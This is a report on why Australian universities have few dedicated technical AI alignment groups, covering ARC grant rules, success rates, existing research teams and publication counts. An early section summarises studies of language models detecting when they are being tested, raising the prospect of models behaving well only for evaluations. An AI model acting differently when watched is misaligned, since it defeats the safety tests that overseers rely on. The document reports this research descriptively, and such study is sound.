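# Why Australian universities have few technical AI alignment groups

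## What a technical alignment group is and how Australian university research works

Technical alignment research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, including as those systems grow more capable. AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities all do some. Australian universities have strong research in machine learning, the branch of computing behind modern AI, and in the ethics of AI, but few have a group whose main work is alignment. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the research and more of how Australian universities hire researchers and fund their work.

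### What alignment researchers do

Developers build a modern AI model by choosing a training procedure and a large body of data. Training then adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, so nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of such networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

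One kind of alignment research tries to find out what a network has learned. In 2014 two researchers looked inside an image classifier and found that its first layers responded to edges and its deeper layers to more complicated patterns. Others soon examined language networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, though nobody had programmed them to. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features like these from models with billions of parameters. Safety researchers hope one day to look for deception inside the network instead of relying on the model's answers. Barez and colleagues say they are unsure whether current methods are good enough for that.

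Another kind asks whether a model behaves differently when someone is watching. Safety tests are only useful if the model acts in the test as it would in ordinary use, and a model that can spot a test could behave well just for the occasion. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so that guessing gives 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each family of closed commercial models the newest did best. (Spotting a test is not the same as behaving differently in one, and the study measured only the spotting.)

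In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a university team at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, studied the same problem by examining the internal activity of six open-weight models (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of such models. The team reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The team used the average difference in internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to define a direction. They then measured where new prompts fell along it, which let them separate test questions from ordinary conversation in all six models, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. A second AI model, acting as judge, found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.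 But when the researchers pushed a model's internal activity towards the "test" end of the direction, its answers more often mentioned being tested.

Three people at an academic institute used free models to produce a real result about a current safety problem. They ran the last experiment on only four of the six models because they lacked the computing power for the rest.

### Alignment, safety and ethics

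AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI, and it includes alignment, testing, security and governance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Stopping a criminal from using a chatbot to write malicious software is therefore safety work but mostly not alignment work, because the problem is what the user wants.

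AI ethics, now often called responsible AI, covers fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and the social effects of AI. Someone in this field might ask whether a bank's lending model treats applicants equally, and who is responsible when it doesn't.

Alignment research overlaps with fairness research. The international report's definition of alignment covers "human intentions, values, or norms", possibly those of a whole society, and much fairness research fits that definition. An ethicist could also reasonably point out that a biased hiring model has failed to do what its designers intended. Because the two fields share vocabulary, counting Australian alignment groups by searching for the word would give too high a number. For example, Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre*, a joint venture with the national science agency, describes its focus as aligning AI with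 societal values and expectations, and then lists fairness, transparency and privacy.

The narrow definition is a choice. Under the broad one, the scarcity would disappear only because existing work had been relabelled, and Australia would have no more people studying whether a model can game its tests.

### What counts as a dedicated group

A dedicated group is a university team whose main stated purpose is technical alignment. It has several researchers or doctoral students, and its lead is an academic in a continuing position, meaning one with no end date.

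A lone professor with an interest in alignment does not meet this test, however good their papers are. Students have no team to join, and the university's alignment research ends when the professor leaves.

A single grant does not create an alignment group either. The Alignment Project is an international fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute's announcement of the fund's first awards, lists a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Their project is alignment research, but their departments will still focus on economics when the grant ends.

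For a different reason, a policy centre does not count as a technical alignment group either. It may have a director, a dozen staff and "AI risk" in its name, but if its staff study laws and institutions, nobody there is analysing how models work or training students to do so.

The test concerns how researchers are organised, not how good their work is. Researchers working separately could still publish good alignment papers in a country with no dedicated groups, but the country would lack a place that reliably trains students to become alignment researchers. "Several" is also imprecise, and a lead with two doctoral students is a borderline case.

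### How a university group forms and survives

A group usually begins when a university appoints an academic to a continuing post. The university pays the salary mainly from its own budget and expects the academic to teach in return. The academic has to win funding for nearly everything else the group needs.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) is the main source of competitive grants for research outside medicine, and its Discovery Projects scheme funds projects that researchers propose themselves. The ARC's *Discovery Program Grant Guidelines (2024 edition)* allow a grant to pay for research associates, who are typically postdoctoral researchers, as well as doctoral students' living stipends, specialised computing equipment and up to $50,000 a year of teaching relief for each chief investigator (all sums are in Australian dollars). A grant cannot pay the chief investigator's own salary.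 The chief investigator must already work at least one day a week at an eligible institution, in practice nearly always a university, or hold an honorary appointment at one. Someone employed by a nonprofit could in principle lead a project through an honorary appointment, but most people need a university job first.

Australian Research Council (ARC) fellowships have offered a way around this by paying a researcher's salary directly. The ARC (2024) offered them at early, middle and senior career stages. In its *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (2026), the ARC announced that it would stop funding dedicated salaried fellowships for mid-career and senior researchers and put the money into projects and early-career researchers instead. A researcher ten years past the doctorate who wants to return to Australia and start a group will depend more on a university being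 willing to create the job.

An ordinary Australian Research Council (ARC) grant supports perhaps one postdoctoral researcher and one or two students. The average ARC project received $720,000 by 2024. In its modelling, the ARC assumed an early-career salary of $97,457 in 2023, plus 30% for superannuation, payroll tax and leave. On those figures, one postdoctoral researcher costs about $127,000 a year, or $380,000 over three years. That is more than half of the average grant, and the rest has to cover students and computing. This estimate is rough because the average mixes schemes of different lengths.

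The funding also doesn't last long. Of the grants awarded in 2023, 75% ran for three years and only 5% for five or more. A doctorate commonly takes between three and four years, so even a student who starts on the first day of a three-year grant can easily still be studying when it ends. The ARC evidently sees the problem, because one stated aim of its new schemes is to make projects long enough for students to finish their degrees within them.

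One of those new schemes, Lead and Mentor, will offer an established researcher up to $250,000 a year in project funds for up to five years, plus two postdoctoral researchers and two research students. That team of five is close to the smallest that would pass the test for a dedicated group. The Australian Research Council expects to make about 50 of these awards per round, across every discipline it funds. The scheme is due to launch in the third quarter of 2027, according to the council's *New NCGP Schemes*.

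Finally, a field needs some graduates to stay on as postdocs, and some postdocs to win continuing posts and start their own groups. A student who began a doctorate in 2026 would finish around 2030, and might need up to another five years as an early-career researcher before leading a group. A university that decided today to build the field from nothing could therefore expect its first home-grown group leaders in the 2030s.

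A new group is fragile because these inputs depend on one another. If the university does not create the post, there may be nobody eligible to apply for the grant. If the grant application fails, the new lecturer has no staff and is still a lone professor. A lead who cannot hire a postdoc has to supervise every experiment while also teaching, and one who has no scholarships to offer will lose good students to industry. In alignment the equipment is mostly compute, meaning processing hardware and time on it. A team that is short of compute must drop experiments, as the Montreal researchers did, or choose questions that need less. If every graduate leaves, the group will end when its founder leaves.

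Other machine learning groups in Australian universities work under the same conditions, and there are plenty of them. The general fragility of university research therefore cannot by itself explain the shortage of alignment groups. A good explanation must also account for why these conditions affect alignment more than, say, computer vision.

### The national bodies

The ARC is the federal government's largest funder of early-stage research outside medicine. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is separate from the universities, although researchers can hold positions at both. Liming Zhu, who leads CSIRO's digital and AI arm, Data61, is also a conjoint professor at the University of New South Wales, according to Adelaide University. The federal government announced Australia's AI Safety Institute in November 2025. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and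 tests AI models and advises on their risks. Independent nonprofits such as Timaeus and the Gradient Institute operate outside government and the universities. Both backed the country's first AI Safety Forum, according to the Gradient Institute (2024).

### Four proposed causes

People have attributed the shortage to grants, compute, researchers leaving and the prominence of AI ethics. These explanations are all plausible, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

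The grants explanation holds that the way Australia awards research money disadvantages alignment proposals. Good evidence for this would show how many alignment proposals were submitted and whether assessors rejected them more often than comparable machine learning proposals. If those figures are unavailable, assessors' comments or applicants' accounts of reshaping a project to suit the scheme would provide some support. A short list of funded alignment projects would not be enough, because the list would also be short if few people had applied.

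According to the compute explanation, Australian academics lack the hardware, or the access to frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time), that serious work requires. Projects that researchers shrank or abandoned for this reason would support it, as would a comparison showing that universities elsewhere acquired alignment groups after they acquired compute. Thriving groups at universities abroad with equally little compute would count against it. The Montreal study is already slight evidence that useful work does not always need much compute.

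The third explanation is that Australia trains capable people and then loses them to overseas laboratories and universities. Career records could show this if they covered who finished a relevant doctorate, where they went, and whether anyone in Australia had offered them a job. But graduates cannot join groups that do not exist, so departures might be a result of the shortage as much as a cause of it. Evidence on whether the people who left had turned down good alignment posts in Australia, or had none to turn down, would help show which.

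The ethics explanation is the hardest to test. On this view, universities and funders came to treat "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" as the natural academic response to AI's risks, so posts, centres and students went there. Counting ethics centres proves little, since a university can have both an ethics centre and an alignment group. Evidence that ethics work displaced alignment work would support the explanation, such as a funding call limited to fairness and transparency, or a hiring committee that considered its AI safety needs already met.

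## Which technical alignment work exists in Australian universities

As of December 2026, no university team in Australia clearly qualifies as a dedicated group. The closest is a collective of reinforcement learning researchers at Federation University and Deakin University in Victoria, with some members at the University of New South Wales (UNSW). Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra worked for years on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, but the professor behind that work is now at Google DeepMind in London. Elsewhere there are responsible AI centres, short programmes and probably some individual researchers. Universities keep no common register of research groups and update their staff pages irregularly, so this count could omit a small team.

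### Agent theory at the ANU

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of the best possible agent for a world it knows nothing about. The definition is exact, but nobody can run AIXI because it would need unlimited computation.

AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that could simulate an environment as a possible description of its world. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler worlds count for more. After each observation, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced a different one. It then scores each possible plan by adding up the rewards the plan would earn under the remaining programs, each multiplied by that program's weight. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest score.

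Safety researchers like AIXI because they can prove theorems about it. If an ideal agent goes wrong in some way, more computing power will not fix it.

One such theorem concerns the starting weights, which depend on the language used to write the programs. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that experience doesn't always correct a poor choice. They used what they named the dogmatic prior, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes. An agent with this prior starts out nearly certain that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy.

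Suppose the policy is to stay in one room, which earns 0.1 a step, when going outside would earn 1. The agent starts out 99% sure that going outside would mean zero reward from then on, so it values going outside at no more than 0.01 a step and stays in. What it sees in the room is equally likely whether or not that belief is true, so it remains 99% sure. It stays in the room forever, even though it has reasoned correctly from its evidence. Proving that an agent learns perfectly from experience is therefore not enough to show that it will behave well, because its behaviour can also depend on its initial beliefs.

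Work on the theory continues. Hutter's original definition of AIXI places the agent outside its environment, whereas any real machine is part of its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI that models its own actions by the same rules as its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with a wider class of utility functions, partly because people who want an aligned agent may need to specify its goals themselves.

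The obvious objection to AIXI is that nobody trains it. In an abstract for *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held in late 2025, Hutter wrote that the theory reduces all the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones, though an engineer might reply that the computational problems are the hard part.

The ANU no longer has a group dedicated to this work. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter describes himself as a senior researcher at DeepMind, where he moved in 2019, and an honorary professor at the ANU. His last news item before the move, from 2018, announced that PhD scholarships and a postdoctoral position had been postponed. While at the ANU, he was awarded US$276,000 for alignment work by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, according to its undated grant record, *The Control Problem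 for Universal AI*.

Hutter's group at the ANU does not meet the definition, which requires a lead in a continuing academic post, because his main job is at a company. As an honorary professor he can still advise students, and the ANU may have some who work on these questions. The group might not have met the definition in 2018 either, because Hutter describes the centre of his research as universal AI, and alignment is only one use for it.

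### Multi-objective learning at Federation and Deakin

Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale at Federation, and Richard Dazeley at Deakin, work on a more practical problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The designer normally writes the reward as a single number, which gives the agent no incentive to account for anything the designer left out. Vamplew's example, in Federation University Australia's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024), is a self-driving car that learns to arrive quickly by speeding and driving on the wrong side of the road.

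Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives an agent separate rewards for, say, speed, safety and fuel use. A utility function of the reward totals then determines which behaviour is best.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argued that a weighted sum of objectives makes some good compromises unreachable. It was a reply to *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which David Silver and three colleagues argued that maximising reward could produce all the abilities of intelligence, and that a single number could represent weighted combinations of objectives.

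For example, suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. If the designer combines the scores using any weights that add up to one, the first or second route will score at least 5 and the third will score 4, so the robot never takes the third. If the designer instead tells the robot to maximise the worse of the two scores, it takes the third route, because that route's worse score is 4 and the other routes' is 0.

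Somebody still has to specify the objectives and the utility function, and a bad utility function can do as much damage as a bad reward. The stronger argument for the method is that it makes mistakes easier to correct, because an agent can learn a set of policies, each with a different balance between objectives, and switch between them without retraining.

Hadassah Harland of Deakin and four colleagues, including Dazeley and Vamplew, built an agent of this kind in 2023. After each action, it observes how a human user reacts. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of what the user wants and picks a policy that fits. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise, identifies this as the earliest attempt at a system that apologises autonomously and finds very few other technical studies.

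The group has also tried to stop agents from disturbing things that designers forgot to include in the reward. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) added a second reward that discourages the agent from changing its surroundings. The agent can make up for a change by reversing it, so a robot vacuum cleaner can move a chair to clean underneath but has an incentive to put it back. They trained agents on rewards that left out part of what the designers wanted, and scored them on a separate measure that the agents never saw. They reported benefits over an ordinary single-reward agent, but also found that errors in the agent's estimates of future reward can disrupt its choices when the utility function is more complicated than a weighted sum.

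### When the agent still needs its rewards

Most recently, the group identified a previously overlooked drawback of the method. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) demonstrates it with a two-move toy problem.

The first move earns the agent either 4 points on objective A and none on objective B, or the reverse, with equal probability. On the second move it can choose 4 points on A or 4 points on B. Its utility is the lower of its two totals. An agent that knows what it has already earned can choose the other objective and finish with 4 and 4, for a utility of 4. An agent that doesn't know will choose wrong half the time and finish with 8 and 0, for a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

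So an agent like this, unlike an ordinary single-reward agent with a fixed policy, needs to keep receiving rewards after training, even if it has stopped learning. This is easy in a video game, because the game keeps score anyway. But engineers who train robots to fold clothes or open doors may measure success with thermal cameras and motion sensors that a robot in a customer's house won't have.

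Having a second model estimate the missing rewards would not help in the toy problem. That model would learn the average result of the first move, 2 and 2, which doesn't help the agent decide what to do next, so the agent would still average 2. Vamplew and Foale then add a different opening move that guarantees a result of 3 and 3. An agent trained with full information would not take it, but an agent that will never see its true rewards should. They recommend training such agents from the beginning on the estimated rewards they will have later.

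The finding matters for safety if one of the objectives is to limit harm. An agent with a broken sensor could lose track of how much harm it had already done and choose its next action as though it had done none.

That result still concerns a problem with a handful of states. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most existing methods are efficient only with a few objectives, and that most studies use two to four. Representing the basic human values in one psychological theory would require ten. Their overview covers other teams' experiments on large language models, including one with 19 objectives.

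### Whether the collective is a dedicated group

Vamplew and Dazeley lead the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective, a group of academics and students from Federation, Deakin and UNSW. The group has the senior staff that the ANU lacks. Vamplew has been a full professor since 2023, according to Federation University Australia's staff profile, *Professor Peter Vamplew*, and is an associate dean. Dazeley is deputy head of Deakin's school of information technology and leads a programme on explainable, human-aligned systems, according to Deakin University's *Professor Richard Dazeley*.

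The collective also has students, but few appear to work on alignment. Vamplew's profile lists seven current research students across the three universities. One is writing a thesis on apologetic AI. Another studies how reinforcement learning systems can detect unfamiliar situations, which is at least close to safety research. The other topics include monitoring pollen, securing internet-connected devices and optimising cheese production.

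His grants are similarly mixed. Two since 2023 have AI safety in the title, one of $126,500 from Founders Pledge, a UK-based charitable initiative, and one of $12,500 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in the United States. Their total of $139,000 would pay one postdoctoral researcher for slightly over a year. Vamplew also shared four defence grants between 2017 and 2022, worth about $530,000 in total, for work on adversaries, teams and multi-agent learning. He was one of several investigators on a $1 million grant for a project on soil and crops. Federation University Australia lists no Australian Research Council grant for him.

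In *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, an application on the charitable funding site Manifund, the three academics wrote that their safety research had gone more slowly than they wanted because they lacked money for it and had to spend more of their time on other funded projects. Their one research assistant's contract would end in mid-2025, and they were asking for enough to rehire that person for a year.

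The plan was for several people to each write a reward for the same task without consulting one another, and for the agent to learn from all of the rewards at once. The academics hoped these people would make different mistakes, which a suitable utility function could cancel out. NASA tried something similar with independently written software in the 1980s. The project was cheap, and the academics expected to pay 100 volunteers only about $900 in total, so nearly all of the budget was for the assistant's salary.

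The strict count, which excludes the collective, is fairer because technical alignment is not the collective's main stated purpose. Federation describes the collective's focus as reinforcement learning and related topics, and the collective's leaders have said that other projects took their time. A generous count would include it and give Australia one dedicated group. With secure funding for three or four people, the collective could probably meet the strict standard within a year.

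### The other universities

The visible groups at Adelaide University and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) have purposes other than technical alignment. Some staff at Adelaide's Responsible AI Research Centre, whose partners include the South Australian government, may still do technical alignment work. The main tasks of UTS's Cross Lab Responsible AI Research Group are to propose standards and guidelines, promote research and discussion on ethical practice, and build collaborations. The group is also interested in robustness and security, which can overlap with alignment.

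The University of Sydney hosted the most ambitious recent event, a programme at its Sydney Mathematical Research Institute from 3 November to 12 December 2025 for mathematicians who wanted to work on AI safety but had no clear way into the field. Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about looking inside neural networks, and Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute took questions on the state of technical safety research. Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne, whose singular learning theory group does some of its work with the nonprofit Timaeus, was one of the organisers. A visiting programme like this can start collaborations, but it does not create continuing posts or enrol doctoral students.

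UNSW has members in the Federation and Deakin collective, and its AI Institute has helped to test AI agents. The evidence for UNSW, Monash and Sydney is too limited to rule out a small alignment team at any of them. "None" therefore covers only groups that are easy to find, and the true number could be one or two higher.

### Who does the government's technical testing

In 2025, the Australian government got most of the technical AI safety work it needed from outside the universities. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of governments that cooperate on the science of AI safety, ran its third joint testing exercise that year. The exercise tested AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cybersecurity.

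Australia contributed to both strands, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Four organisations did the technical work: CSIRO's Data61, the nonprofit Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and UNSW's AI Institute, which is the only one that belongs to a university. The work was mostly safety testing and only partly alignment research, since an agent that leaks a password may have misunderstood its user or been tricked.

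Another list is much weaker evidence. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which introduces a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, names the Australian contributors as Liming Zhu of Data61, the Gradient Institute and three other organisations. It names no university, but the department was listing contributors from civil society and industry, so it would have had no reason to include one.

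The line between university and non-university work is also blurred, since Zhu holds a position at UNSW too. Universities provide venues and audiences for work that others organise or fund. For example, the Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* took place at the University of Sydney in July, with sponsorship from the federal industry department. Still, an Australian graduate who wants a full-time job in technical safety has more obvious places to apply outside universities than inside them.

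### Australia's share of the papers

Australia looks much stronger when measured by publication counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts 1,186 research articles from 2019 to 2024 in its *AI safety* tables with at least one author at an Australian organisation. That is 2% of the world total and puts Australia seventh. Those articles average 50.9 citations each, the highest among the ten leading countries.

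Australia is not in ETO's top ten countries by number of AI articles of all kinds. France is tenth with 40,424 articles, or about 2.2% of the total, so Australia's share must be lower than that. Its share of safety articles is therefore about as large as its share of all AI articles, or larger.

| Articles, 2019–2024 | AI safety | All AI |
|---|---|---|
| Australian articles | 1,186 | fewer than 40,424 |
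| Australia's share | 2% | below about 2.2% |
| Australian articles among the most cited | 230 | 8,212 |
| Australia's share of the most cited | 4% | 5% |

The gap in the last row is mostly rounding. Worked out from the article counts, the shares are about 4.2% and 4.5%.

These figures cover AI safety research broadly, not just alignment, so they are consistent with an absence of alignment groups. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* describes its definition of AI safety as very broad, including security and related concerns, and its figures as estimates. An article on protecting an image classifier from hackers could qualify, as could some work in responsible AI. Australia's 2% share might therefore include no papers on whether models deceive their users.

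The method also introduces errors. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO's staff wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time on a sample. They used the rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in their database. The classifier sometimes flags articles unrelated to safety. It could also miss relevant papers with unusual vocabulary, such as those on AIXI.

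Under ETO's method, a joint paper also counts as a full article for every country where an author worked. The reply to Silver has 12 authors, three of whom worked in Australia. The others worked in the United States, Sweden, Brazil, Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland, so the paper would count once for each of seven countries.

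## How research grants are awarded and what they pay for

An academic who wanted to build an alignment group in Australia would probably start with the Australian Research Council's (ARC) Discovery Projects scheme. A few steps in its selection process could put a small new field at a disadvantage, although nothing in its rules counts against alignment. The ARC has acknowledged the most important of these problems.

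### From a two-page pitch to a decision

A lecturer who wants to study why language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested could apply to the Discovery Projects scheme, which can pay between $30,000 and $500,000 a year for up to five years. The lecturer would first write a two-page expression of interest, which doesn't include a budget. According to the Australian Research Council's *Now Open*, the scheme's 2024 guidelines still apply to the round for funding in 2027, with one variation.

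The lecturer also has to choose field-of-research codes, the standard numbers Australia uses to classify disciplines. The main code determines which of five panels will rank the proposal. Alignment has no code of its own, so this proposal would probably fall under artificial intelligence or machine learning and go to the panel for engineering, information and computing. That panel received 1,120 of the 4,063 expressions of interest in the 2026 round, more than any other, according to the Australian Research Council's *Discovery Projects Expressions of Interest* (2025).

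The ARC uses all the codes to choose three readers from its College of Experts, a standing body of researchers based in Australia. The readers give 70% of the marks for the project and 30% for the people proposing it. The ARC adjusts for harsh and lenient readers, averages the three scores and ranks the proposals within each panel. In the 2026 round it invited the top 28% to submit full applications, and the rest had no right of reply.

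An alignment proposal is most likely to be disadvantaged at this first stage. The Australian Research Council reviewed the two-stage process after three rounds and acknowledged that proposals in emerging sub-fields "may not have benefited from direct review by deep subject-matter experts" (*Review of the Discovery Projects 2-step application process*, 2026). The two-page pitch was also too short for some complex projects, and some strong ones scored poorly at that stage but did well as full applications.

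The review does not mention alignment, so the rest is inference. Australia has no dedicated alignment group, so the College probably has few members who have led alignment research. Three machine learning professors could be able to judge the lecturer's methods and still doubt that the problem is worth $700,000. The lecturer has two pages to describe the project and persuade them that it is.

The ARC has a safeguard against a single low score. If the readers differ by more than two letter grades, it also checks the middle score, and shortlists the proposal if that score would have been high enough. It shortlisted 43 proposals this way in the 2026 round. With a hypothetical cut-off of 75 out of 100 and scores of 82, 80 and 45, the average of 69 would fail, but the middle score of 80 would get the proposal shortlisted. The rule doesn't help if two readers miss the point, which is the greater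 risk for a proposal in an unfamiliar field. If the scores were 82, 50 and 45, the middle score would be 50, and the proposal would still fail.

A shortlisted lecturer writes a full application, which the ARC marks differently: 45% for quality and innovation, 30% for the investigators, 15% for benefit and 10% for feasibility. Outside specialists, called detailed assessors, can now read it. In the 2025 round they wrote 3,260 reports on 1,132 applications, nearly three per application, according to the ARC. The lecturer sees their comments, without names, and can reply in writing to clear up misunderstandings.

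But the detailed assessors only advise. Two College members on a selection committee take charge of each application. The committee reads the reports and the reply, then gives its own scores and ranks the applications. Even if an alignment researcher in London wrote a very favourable report, Australian generalists would decide how much weight to give it.

The proposal could also lose marks for benefit, though this too is inference. Those marks cover benefits to Australia and contributions to government priorities, and the lecturer must add a plain-English statement of the national interest. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and making those models safer would benefit Australians along with everyone else, so an assessor might reasonably ask why Australia should pay. If an assessor took off a third of the marks for benefit, the proposal would lose 5 points in 100, which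 would matter only near the cut-off.

The board of the Australian Research Council (ARC) makes the final decision on grants after considering peer reviewers' advice and the government's priorities (Australian Research Council, 2025). The education minister can block a grant only for reasons of security, defence or international relations. The government's priorities probably exclude few proposals, because the ARC estimates that about 80% of the research it funds already supports a national priority.

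The process takes most of a year. The 2026 round opened on 31 October 2024, and the ARC announced the first results on 28 October 2025, although applicants who miss the shortlist hear within three months. The wait is awkward for anyone studying language models, because applicants cannot change the team or basic design after the first stage. A lecturer who planned a project around the best models of late 2024 would have started work on it in 2026. The delay also affects other research on current models, so it cannot explain why alignment in particular has so few groups.

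### Who wins

In the five rounds before the ARC introduced the two-page stage, 19.3% of applications succeeded on average. The short form was quicker to write, so more people applied. Proposals rose from 2,590 in the 2024 round to 4,147 in the 2025 round, and the success rate fell from 16.3% to 12.9% even though the ARC funded more projects. The ARC's report on the 2025 round gives a success rate of 47.3%, but that counts only shortlisted applicants.

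The overall rate hides some large differences.

| Discovery Projects, 2026 round | Share of initial proposals funded |
|---|---|
| All proposals | about 13% |
| Engineering, information and computing | 12.2% |
| Early-career (up to 5 years after the doctorate) | 5.4% |
| Mid-career (6 to 15 years) | 12.0% |
| Senior (16 years or more) | 14.9% |
| With a College of Experts member on the team | 27.0% |
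| Without one | 12.1% |

Proposals with a College member on the team succeeded more than twice as often as the others. The Australian Research Council attributes this to the members' seniority and research records, and notes that a gap already existed before the two-page stage. It also says it strictly monitored conflicts of interest. If that explanation is right, favouritism does not disadvantage alignment researchers, but they still have few people with that seniority and research record to include on a proposal.

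New fields also tend to have young researchers, and early-career applicants won only about 11 grants from 204 proposals. The ARC attributes this to Discovery Projects' focus on established investigators.

Younger researchers have been able to apply for the Discovery Early Career Researcher Award. The Australian Research Council (ARC) made 200 of these awards in one recent round, worth about $514,000 each, according to its *$102.7 million to empower 200 early-career researchers driving Australia’s future innovation*. Each award pays a salary for three years and up to $50,000 a year in project costs. An alignment researcher who won one would have three years of independence but no team. Academic Jobs, a careers website, puts the success rate at 13.1% for 2026, about the same as for Discovery Projects. From 2027 the ARC plans to offer similar terms through its new Initiate Fellowships, with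 about 300 awards a round.

A single Australian Laureate Fellowship could have funded a whole new research group. It pays a professor and two postdoctoral researchers for five years, two research students for four, and up to $300,000 a year in project costs, according to the Australian Research Council (ARC)'s *Discovery Program Grant Guidelines* (2025). The ARC is closing the scheme, and its nearest successor, Lead and Mentor, will not pay the leader's salary.

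### What an average grant buys

In the round announced in October 2025, the ARC gave $376.37 million to 526 projects, an average of about $716,000, according to a tracker of ARC results on Lightnews (2025). The year before, 536 projects shared $342 million, an average of $638,000. Computing and engineering projects averaged slightly less, about $609,000, after the ARC cut their budgets to 85% of the amount requested.

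We can estimate what a grant pays for using the ARC's cost for an early-career researcher, about $127,000 a year, and an assumed student stipend of $35,000. The university pays the lead researcher.

| | Three years | Four years |
|---|---|---|
| One average grant | $716,000 | $716,000 |
| One postdoctoral researcher and one student | $485,000 | $647,000 |
| One postdoctoral researcher and two students | $590,000 | $787,000 |
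| Two postdoctoral researchers and two students | $970,000 | $1,294,000 |
| Two average grants | $1,431,000 | $1,431,000 |

One grant can pay a postdoctoral researcher and two students for three years, with about $42,000 a year left for computing, travel and other expenses. Over four years, which is long enough for most students to finish, it can support only one student. These estimates slightly overstate what a grant can cover because the salary figure dates from 2023.

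A group of five, with a lead, two postdoctoral researchers and two students, needs two average grants at once, which is also the most that one person can hold as a chief investigator under the Discovery Program. At a success rate of 12%, a lead who submitted one proposal a year would have slightly less than a one-in-three chance of winning at least one grant in three years. A strong researcher would have better odds, and colleagues could apply too.

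Computer vision groups have to make the same calculations, but a department with six computer vision academics can spread the risk. When one academic's grant ends, another's may be starting, and a good postdoctoral researcher can move across to it. A lone alignment lecturer has no colleagues in the field to share the risk with. Ordinary grant rules might therefore hold back a new field more than an established one, though this is an inference.

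### Which safety projects the ARC has funded

At least two projects in the October 2025 round come close to technical alignment. Monash's information technology faculty leads one on interactive, personalised and safe AI agents, according to the university's *Monash’s Faculty of IT receives $2M+ in 2026 round*. Tongliang Liu and Yu Yao won funding for another, "Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLMs" (large language models). A third, on robust logic-based planning, might count under a loose definition.

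Two projects out of 526 is 0.4%. The true share could be higher, since a project on how networks represent information may be useful for alignment even if its title doesn't mention alignment.

Neither of the two uses the word alignment. "Vulnerabilities" is a computer security term that usually means weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Monash lists safety after interactivity and personalisation. The researchers may have described what they study, or they may have chosen words they expected assessors to like.

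The Australian Research Council (ARC) also funds research on the social effects of AI, including a large centre on automated decision-making and society. The ARC's *Over $370 million invested in fundamental research to advance Australia's knowledge* highlights, among other Discovery Projects, one on workplace fatigue in the age of AI. Australian Manufacturing's *$344M ARC investment to support research across Australia* reports that the ARC's 2026 Future Fellowships, for mid-career researchers, provided more than $344 million for over 290 projects, in research areas that include AI.

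One of those fellowships, at the University of Notre Dame Australia, is titled "AI-Mediated Spirituality in Australia: Protecting Wellbeing, Reducing Risk", according to the Australian Research Council's grants data. A search of project titles for "AI" and "risk" would find it but miss the project on language models.

### National priorities and industry partners

The ARC's reforms will create one scheme, Prioritise, that is large enough to fund many alignment groups by itself. It will award about three projects a round $4 million to $6 million a year for up to seven years. At the costs given above, $4 million a year would pay for the staff and students of twelve five-person groups. But the government or the ARC's board would first have to choose a priority that covers alignment. The applicants would also need to involve several institutions and an outside partner, and the education minister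 would have to approve the grant.

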